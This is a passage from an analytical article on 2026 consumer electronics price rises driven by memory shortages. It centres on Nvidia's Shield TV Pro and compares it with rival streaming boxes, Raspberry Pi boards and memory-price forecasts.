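Nintendo's price increases for the Switch 2 varied widely by region, although the console has the same amount of memory everywhere. According to PC Gamer's *Nintendo is raising the price of the Switch 2 later this year* (2026), the price rose by about 6% in Europe, 8% in Canada, 11% in the United States and 20% in Japan. Exchange rates and local competition evidently influenced the increases, along with the cost of memory.

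Companies that earn money from games may still raise device prices substantially. Herrera reports that Microsoft said it would raise Xbox console prices by $100 to $150, depending on the version, and stop selling the 2 TB models. Nvidia's $100 increase would have looked less strange if Olšan had compared the Shield with an Xbox.

### Other streaming boxes

Apple was the first large streaming-box maker to raise prices, on June 25. Fortune (2026) quotes Apple's explanation that AI data centers had created "an extraordinary surge in demand for memory and storage". Like Nvidia, Apple was charging more for old hardware, as its current Apple TV dated from 2022. In the top-rated comment at MacRumors, a reader made the same objection as Olšan, that memory costs could not explain a $100 increase.

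Apple's prices give some support to that suspicion. The Ethernet model's price rose by $30 more than the Wi-Fi model's, and the main memory difference is the Ethernet model's extra 64 GB of storage. If flash accounted for the whole $30, its price would have risen by 47 cents per gigabyte. In November, the full price of large SSDs was only 14 to 26 cents per gigabyte. Apple may pay more per gigabyte for smaller chips, but it may also have wanted a higher profit on the better model.

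Roku raised its prices in July because of shortages of memory and other components, a Roku executive told The Desk. The company had expected to benefit from the memory shortage. In May its chief executive, Anthony Wood, told investors that Roku kept its costs down by "just using less memory" and by designing products that could use several types.

Tom's Guide's *Some streaming sticks are doubling in price* lists the other changes. The basic Streaming Stick went from $30 to $40, the Stick Plus from $40 to $60 and the Stick 4K from $50 to $80. The largest rise was 60%, so none of these Roku prices doubled, despite the headline. Wood was partly right, because the cheapest stick rose by only $10, though that was a third of its old price.

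Amazon said in August that it had absorbed higher memory and storage costs "for as long as we could". The price of its Fire TV Stick 4K Max, which has as much storage as the Shield and two-thirds as much DRAM, rose by only $25. The price of the 16 GB Kindle, an e-reader with the same amount of storage, rose by $40.

Google at first gave no reason for raising the price of its TV Streamer. It later blamed "rising component costs" in a statement to 9to5Google, which TechRepublic quotes. The company did not mention memory.

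The Google TV Streamer has more DRAM than the Shield and twice as much storage, but it cost half as much before the increases. Both prices rose by 50%, so the Shield's rose by twice as many dollars. If memory costs fully explained both increases, the Shield's should have been smaller in dollars and much smaller as a percentage. Either Google absorbed much of the rise in its memory costs, or Nvidia paid much more for its memory, had other costs or increased its profit.

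Google could well have absorbed some of the higher memory cost. Google, Amazon and Roku all earn money from advertising and services after they sell a streaming device, so they have good reason to keep the price low. The Desk reports that Fox is buying Roku for $22 billion, largely for its advertising business. The Shield runs Google's software and shows Google's recommendations, so Nvidia has much less to gain from each additional owner.

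Walmart's Onn 4K Pro has 3 GB of DRAM, the same as the Shield, and 32 GB of storage. Notebookcheck reports that the 2026 version costs $59.88, up from $44.73 for the old version before Walmart phased it out. 9to5Google's *Walmart doubles the price of its cheapest Google TV streaming stick* gives the increase as $10, probably because it uses a higher earlier price.

In the middle case for the Shield, its memory and storage alone cost about $80 in the autumn of 2026. Walmart was selling a complete box with at least as much of both for $20 less. Walmart may have bought memory before the steepest price increases, or it may be selling the box at a loss to attract customers. 9to5Google found the new model hard to get, so Walmart may not have been able to build as many as it wanted at that cost. Still, the low price makes the higher estimates for the Shield less convincing.

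Walmart's cheapest streaming stick, which plays high-definition video but not 4K, cost $15 in 2023 and later about $20. Android Authority reports that it now costs $30 and that Walmart gave no explanation. Walmart also sold a newer 4K stick for $20 before its official launch, then raised the price to $40.

### Setting prices during a shortage

A company that cannot get enough parts may charge more than its costs require. According to a Fortune (2026) analysis of Apple's price increases, companies normally cut prices to attract buyers, but in a shortage they raise them until demand falls to what they can produce.

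Suppose Nvidia can get enough LPDDR4 for 50,000 boxes a year, but 80,000 people want one at $200. If it keeps that price, shops run out and resellers make the profit. If it raises the price until only 50,000 people want one, shops stay stocked and Nvidia earns more. The new price then depends on what buyers will pay, even though the memory shortage is real.

The Shield's price may have risen so much more per gigabyte than the Google TV Streamer's because stocks of the Pro had run low before the increase and its buyers have few good substitutes. Simons recommends the Google TV Streamer and the Onn 4K Pro as the best alternatives, but warns that few boxes match the Pro's features. The Pro cost $100 more than Google's box in the spring and $150 more in October, so Nvidia evidently expected many customers to buy it anyway.

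Competitors' prices may also have influenced Nvidia. The prices of the Roku Ultra, the Google TV Streamer and the Shield all rose by exactly 50%, although the devices contain different amounts of memory and started at different prices. Their costs are unlikely to have justified the same percentage increase. More likely, each company chose a familiar round price, and those that acted later could see what their rivals were charging.

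### Raspberry Pi's prices by capacity

Raspberry Pi sells otherwise similar boards with different amounts of LPDDR4, the same family of memory as the Shield's. Its price changes therefore show how much it charges for each extra gigabyte, which can't be worked out from Nvidia's single price for the Pro.

Raspberry Pi first raised prices in October 2025, on its Compute Modules (boards that customers build into their own devices) and a few other products. heise online's *Raspberry Pi is struggling with memory prices* reports increases of $5 to $10. Raspberry Pi's founder, Eben Upton, said that LPDDR4 memory already cost more than twice as much as in 2024 and that the company had accepted lower margins until then.

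Raspberry Pi extended the increases to its main boards in December. In February 2026, it raised prices by $10 for boards with 2 GB of memory, $15 for 4 GB, $30 for 8 GB and $60 for 16 GB. It raised them again in April, October and November. The table gives the total change over the year.

| Board | Price before December 2025 | Price in November 2026 | Rise | Rise per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4, 2 GB | $45 | $67.50 | $22.50 | $11.25 |
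| Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | $55 | $100 | $45 | $11.25 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, 8 GB | $75 | $165 | $90 | $11.25 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 2 GB | $50 | $77.50 | $27.50 | $13.75 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 4 GB | $60 | $110 | $50 | $12.50 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB | $80 | $175 | $95 | $11.88 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 16 GB | $120 | $385 | $265 | $16.56 |

The prices of the three Raspberry Pi 4 boards rose by exactly the same amount per gigabyte, $11.25, which suggests that the company based the increases on memory. The price of the new 3 GB board supports this. It costs $83.75, exactly halfway between the 2 GB and 4 GB boards. Before December 2025 the halfway point was $50, so it has risen by $33.75, or $11.25 for each of the 3 GB.

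Raspberry Pi charged about $34 more for the same amount of similar memory, while Nvidia raised the Shield's price by $100. Part of the $66 gap is the Shield's 16 GB of flash, since Raspberry Pi's boards have no built-in storage, but storage alone could explain the gap only if flash were very expensive. Raspberry Pi was also passing on only part of its higher costs and using up cheap memory from 2025, so its increase suggests a minimum for the Shield.

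Raspberry Pi's prices also depend on its stocks and suppliers. In November, Upton raised the price of the 16 GB Compute Module 5 by half as much as the price of the 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5, and didn't change the price of the Raspberry Pi 500+, a keyboard computer with 16 GB of memory. In April, Raspberry Pi kept the 4 GB Raspberry Pi 400, another keyboard computer, at $60, but raised the price of the 4 GB Raspberry Pi 4, a bare board, to $100.

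Raspberry Pi did not raise the prices of its oldest boards. They use LPDDR2, an even older type of memory than the Shield's LPDDR4, and the company said in February that it had several years' supply. Manufacturers that rely on old memory have a problem when they need to buy more. If Nvidia had bought enough LPDDR4 in 2024, it could have kept the Shield at $199.99 through the shortage.

### Nvidia's DGX Spark

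Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February 2026. It attributed the change to "worldwide constraints in memory supply" in its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). Nvidia says the computer has 128 GB of memory and 4 TB of storage. The $700 increase is about $5.50 per gigabyte of memory, but it came before most of the year's rise in memory prices.

On October 2, the day the Shield's price increase became widely known, Nvidia introduced a 64 GB DGX Spark, with half the memory of the 128 GB version. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, gives a starting price of $4,999 and describes it as otherwise identical. Because this was the cheaper option, the 128 GB version must have cost more by then. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, writes that Nvidia was struggling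 to keep the machine near its launch price.

These prices allow a rough estimate of what Nvidia charges for memory. Suppose DRAM cost $3.30 per gigabyte when Nvidia launched the DGX Spark. The original 128 GB would have cost $422, leaving $3,577 for everything else. If everything else still costs the same, the 64 GB in the new version accounts for $1,422 of its price, or about $22 per gigabyte.

That figure is too high if the SSD has also become more expensive. If 4 TB of flash rose in line with the price of 1 TB drives, it added $280 to $760, which leaves $10 to $18 per gigabyte for DRAM. Across the full range of $10 to $22 per gigabyte, the Shield's 3 GB would add roughly $20 to $57. These are retail prices, so they include Nvidia's profit on the memory.

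Nvidia therefore seems to charge more for memory in the Shield than in the DGX Spark, unless the Shield's LPDDR4 has become much more expensive than the Spark's LPDDR5X or the Shield's other costs have risen. Nvidia also added a cheaper DGX Spark with less memory but dropped the cheaper Shield.

### Why cheap devices suffer most

A rise in memory prices increases the cost of making a device in proportion to memory's share of that cost. In August, IDC (2026) reported that DRAM and NAND costs had risen by more than 300% in a year. With a 300% rise, a device would cost 30% more to make if memory had been 10% of its cost, and 75% more if memory had been 25%.

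Memory tends to make up a larger share of the cost of cheap devices because software needs a minimum amount of it. A manufacturer can give a cheap phone a plastic case and a basic camera, but the phone still needs enough memory to run Android. An expensive phone has more memory, but it also has a better screen, cameras and processor, which make up more of its cost.

Cheap devices also earn less profit to absorb the increase, a point The Next Web's *Roku raises streaming device prices by up to 60 percent* makes about streaming devices. If costs rise by $10 and prices stay the same, a maker that earned $5 on a $40 stick loses $5, while one that earned $300 on a $1,000 phone still earns $290. Buyers of cheap products are also more likely to decide against a purchase when the price rises.

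TechInsights' *Memory Cost Pressures* (2026) reports that Motorola raised the prices of three low-cost Moto G phones by $70 to $100 in April, and that the middle model now costs $299, almost the same as the Shield TV Pro. Nvidia was therefore not the only company to raise the price of a low-cost device by up to $100, although the phones have more memory than the Shield.

Some manufacturers stopped selling their cheapest products, as Nvidia did with the base Shield. Apple dropped the $599 version of its Mac mini desktop because of DRAM costs, according to The Next Web. IDC reports that phone makers shipped 173 million phones priced under $100 in 2025, but that shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier.

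In forecasts that Android Authority reported in December 2026, IDC expected manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, about two-thirds fewer than the 533 million in 2025. It expected total shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027.

The decline in phone shipments is concentrated among Android phone makers. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* forecast that Android shipments would fall 24.3% in 2026 and that Apple's share of the market would rise. In August, IDC had expected a 16.7% fall in total phone shipments, according to Android Authority's *The budget Android phone is quietly on its way to extinction* (2026). Its December forecast was for a slightly smaller fall.

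In August, IDC expected the average phone price to rise 27.6% in 2026, to $581. In December, it expected a rise of about 29%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Shield's 50% rise, because the average phone price also rises when cheap models disappear. For example, if shops sell equal numbers of a $100 phone and a $500 phone, the average price is $300. If the $100 phone disappears, the average rises 67%, to $500, even though the remaining phone's price hasn't changed.

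## Whether the price is likely to fall

Cheaper memory is unlikely to bring the Shield TV Pro's price down before 2028. In November 2026, TrendForce expected flash prices to start falling early in 2027 but DRAM prices to keep rising into the middle of that year. DRAM probably costs Nvidia more per box than flash does. Nvidia may also keep charging $299.99 for some time after its costs fall.

### Forecasts for DRAM and flash

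The table gives TrendForce's forecasts of quarter-to-quarter changes in contract prices. The DRAM figures for 2026 and 2027 come from a November 18 event in Seoul, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The others come from updates later that month.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +8–13% |
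| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 0 to −5% |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | falls in all products |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | further falls |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | further falls |
| Q1 2028 | first broad fall | no figure |

The DRAM forecasts for the four quarters of 2027 compound to a price increase of 8–31% from late 2026. On November 25, TrendForce said that prices might stop rising in the second half of 2027, which would narrow the range to 8–19%.

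TrendForce had been more bullish in the summer. On August 25, it expected large cloud companies' capital spending to grow by half in 2027 and memory's share of that spending to rise from 47% in 2026 to 68%, which implied that the companies would more than double their spending on memory. By late November, TrendForce expected worldwide DRAM revenue to grow by 69% and NAND revenue by 29%.

TrendForce gave its reasons on November 27, according to the Japanese article *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (すまほん!!, 2026). Companies in the supply chain had begun to review their plans for 2027 and 2028 because the US midterm elections might slow data center construction and new US export rules might limit Asian demand. They also worried that Nvidia might change how it helps to finance neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. Such a change could help to end the shortage, which Nvidia's chips helped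 to create.

In TrendForce's central scenario, DRAM prices first fall across all products in the first quarter of 2028, as supply keeps growing and server shipments grow more slowly. In its weaker scenario, server makers cut their orders further and companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks, so prices start falling one quarter earlier. Nvidia would therefore get no relief on DRAM prices until the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

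Other forecasters broadly agree about 2027. Counterpoint expects smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices around midyear, EconoTimes reports. The industry sources in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) were more pessimistic in October, expecting supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast of strong growth in DRAM output, unless the sources meant the supply left for customers without long-term agreements.

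The memory makers expect the shortage to last longer than TrendForce does. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung predicts a shortage through 2028, and that SK Hynix says signed and pending agreements cover almost all its DRAM output until 2029. Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign agreements early. TrendForce has no such interest, but it revised its outlook for 2027 within four months and badly underestimated the price rises of early 2026, so its prediction that prices will fall in 2028 is very uncertain.

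### Why flash should get cheaper first

Chinese cloud companies cut their planned orders for DRAM and flash in the fourth quarter of 2026. North American cloud companies quickly bought the server DRAM that became available, but their extra orders for data center SSDs were smaller than the Chinese cuts. 권 attributes the SSD cuts to trouble getting AI chips, large existing stocks and slow progress in making money from AI.

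GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that a cloud company that has not secured AI chips for its next installation can also postpone buying the SSDs for it. PC and phone makers can buy less flash without selling fewer devices, by putting less storage in each one.

Supply is growing too. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects flash makers to invest 26.7% more in 2027 and produce 25–30% more bits, partly by stacking more layers and storing four bits in each cell. YMTC, a Chinese company that ranked third in flash shipments in the second quarter of 2026, has become more flexible in price negotiations.

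If flash revenue rises 29% in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, and makers sell 25–30% more bits, the average price per bit will be about the same as in 2026. Because prices roughly doubled during 2026, this rough estimate puts the 2027 average about a fifth below the price at the end of 2026.

### What cheaper memory would save Nvidia

In the earlier middle case, the Pro's memory cost about $80 in the autumn of 2026, with $60 for DRAM and $20 for flash. If DRAM prices follow TrendForce's forecasts, including the one for the fourth quarter of 2026, the Pro's 3 GB will cost $71 to $90 at the end of 2027. Even if the cost of the flash fell by half, to $10, the total would be $81 to $100. Memory costs would still give Nvidia no reason to cut the Pro's price, and might give it a reason to raise it.

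The larger savings would come in 2028. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* describes a forecast by Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities. In Pu's most likely scenario, DRAM prices fall by half that year, from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8. In the extreme scenario, they fall by up to 75%, to $4, close to the price in early 2025.

The next table applies those percentages to the Shield's DRAM, starting from the $71 to $90 above. It assumes that flash costs $10 and that the pass-through is 1.5, as in the middle case.

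| Fall in DRAM prices in 2028 | Memory per box | Saving since autumn 2026 | Price if Nvidia passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $46–55 | $25–34 | $249–263 |
| 75% | $28–33 | $47–52 | $222–229 |

Even if Nvidia passed on its savings as fully as it passed on its higher costs, the Pro would probably settle at around $250. It could return to its old price of $199.99 only if memory became almost as cheap as it was in early 2025 and Nvidia's other costs stayed the same.

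### Whether older memory will follow the forecasts

These estimates assume that the price of the Shield's LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X memory moves in line with DRAM prices as a whole. TrendForce's forecast for 2028 covers all DRAM products, but server memory dominates the market, and the price of older memory could easily move differently.

In July, Gizchina's *DDR4 Prices Are Jumping 50% This Quarter* (2026) reported that DDR4 would keep getting more expensive through 2028 because the large makers were leaving the business. DDR4 contract prices rose steeply over the summer, to $26 for an 8-gigabit chip. On November 27, an 8-gigabit chip cost $42.71 on the spot market, according to 권. With spot prices that far above contract prices, suppliers have little reason to offer contract customers a discount.

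Nanya's sales also suggest that older types of memory were still getting more expensive in the autumn. *Nanya Technology's October revenue hits record high for 12th consecutive month* (Han, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 3% from September to October even though its shipments fell.

The memory market shows some signs of weakness. The spot price of DDR4 slipped by about 1% in late November, and buyers of consumer DRAM preferred to use up their stocks. TrendForce warned that demand for consumer DRAM in 2027 could be weaker than expected.

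None of these figures is for LPDDR4, the memory the Shield uses. Its supply will shrink when Samsung fills its last orders at the end of 2026, but demand will shrink too as phone makers move to newer processors. LPDDR4 could get cheaper before server memory does if demand falls faster than supply, or stay expensive through a general slump in memory prices if supply falls faster.

Nvidia may not benefit from a fall in memory prices. If it placed a last large order with Samsung in the spring of 2026, it has already paid, or agreed to pay, a high price for the memory in every Pro it will sell in 2027 and 2028.

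The outlook for the Shield's storage is better. Evertiq reported in October that phone makers were mostly using up their stocks of eMMC and UFS and buying only enough to stay on good terms with suppliers. Switching to a larger chip could also save money. In late November, the flash for a 64 GB chip cost $13.79 on the spot market, before packaging and a controller. That was far less than 16 GB of MLC flash had cost there in May.

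### Why prices fall more slowly than they rise

Economists have long studied whether companies pass on cost increases faster than cost decreases. Peltzman (2000), in *Prices Rise Faster Than They Fall*, examined 77 consumer goods and 165 producer goods in the United States. For each, he separately estimated how the price responded to increases and decreases in the cost of an important input.

He found that prices reacted faster to cost increases than to decreases in more than two-thirds of the markets. On average, the immediate response to an increase was at least twice as large as the response to a decrease, and the difference lasted at least five to eight months. For example, if a $10 cost increase raised a price by $4 at first, a $10 decrease would at first lower it by $2 or less.

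A common explanation for why prices fall more slowly than they rise is that customers search less when prices are falling. A shop whose costs drop can leave its price alone for a while, because customers who expected to pay that much have little reason to look elsewhere. However, Peltzman found that the gap between the two speeds was no larger in markets with less competition, so a slow fall is not in itself a sign of market power.

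Later research has both challenged and supported the general finding. *New Evidence on Asymmetric Gasoline Price Responses* (Bachmeier and Griffin, 2003) re-examined wholesale gasoline, one of the best-known examples, using daily data and a different statistical method, and found no such gap. That weakens the evidence for a gap in gasoline prices but does not overturn Peltzman's results for other goods.

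In *What Goes Up May Not Come Down* (2020), Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues studied changes in value-added tax, which are easier to measure than changes in a company's costs. Finland cut the tax on hairdressing by 14 percentage points in 2007 and raised it by the same amount in 2012. Hairdressers raised their prices after the increase by about twice as much as they had lowered them after the cut.

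This research makes a delay likely for the Shield but does not show how long it would last. Peltzman found no gap in how one supermarket chain responded to its own costs, and above-average gaps where goods passed through many small wholesalers. Nvidia sells the Pro largely through a few big retailers, so it might pass on a saving faster than average.

Nvidia's record with the Shield suggests the price is unlikely to fall. The Pro's usual price stayed at $199.99 during the memory glut of 2022 and 2023, although cheaper memory could have saved Nvidia only a few dollars per device then. The two earlier Shield price reductions came with less in the box, so a permanent cut on unchanged hardware would be a change from Nvidia's past practice.

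Supply agreements could also delay a fall in Nvidia's costs. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that such agreements may make the industry's booms and slumps milder, and forecasts that memory makers will keep higher margins than in past cycles. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) argues more angrily that the makers have found a way to suppress the price falls buyers used to enjoy.

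### What each explanation predicts

The competing explanations for the Shield's price increase lead to different price expectations, both for 2027, while DRAM stays expensive, and for after DRAM gets cheaper.

| Explanation | While DRAM stays expensive | After DRAM gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Higher component costs | steady supply at about $299.99, or another increase | a cut or longer discounts, after a delay |
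| Scarcity of LPDDR4 | uneven supply at $299.99 or more | no cut, and withdrawal when the memory runs out |
| Pricing to match limited supply | a cut if sales are poor or rivals get cheaper | a cut once Nvidia can build more boxes |
| Nvidia's lack of interest | $299.99, with little effort to restock | $299.99 |
| A last profit from remaining stock | the Pro sells out and does not return | no Pro on sale |

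Supply in 2027 should be the first useful evidence. If shops keep the Pro in stock all year, Nvidia is almost certainly building new boxes rather than selling leftovers, since stocks were already low before the price rose. It could still be using up one last purchase of LPDDR4 memory, though.

A lasting cut in 2027, such as several months at $250, would weaken the cost explanation, because it would show that Nvidia could sell the box for less while DRAM was still getting more expensive. A weekend holiday discount to about $262 would mean little, because it would be the same percentage off as Walmart's largest discount before the price rise, which brought the box down to $174.99.

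If the price stays at $299.99 into 2028, the reason would still be unclear. Nvidia might have lost interest in the product, LPDDR4 might still be scarce, or Nvidia might be using memory it bought at peak prices or be as slow to cut prices as many other companies. Withdrawing the Pro would be almost as ambiguous, because Nvidia could have run out of memory, decided to take its profit and leave, or replaced the Pro with a new model. Even a price cut in 2028 could be a clearance sale before a successor.

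Other companies' prices, especially Raspberry Pi's, would help to interpret such outcomes. In November 2026, the 4 GB Raspberry Pi 4 cost $32.50 more than the 2 GB version, up from $10 more a year earlier. If that gap shrinks back toward $10 and the Pro still costs $299.99 a year after that, the price of new LPDDR4 will no longer be a good explanation, though Nvidia could still be using memory it bought at the peak.
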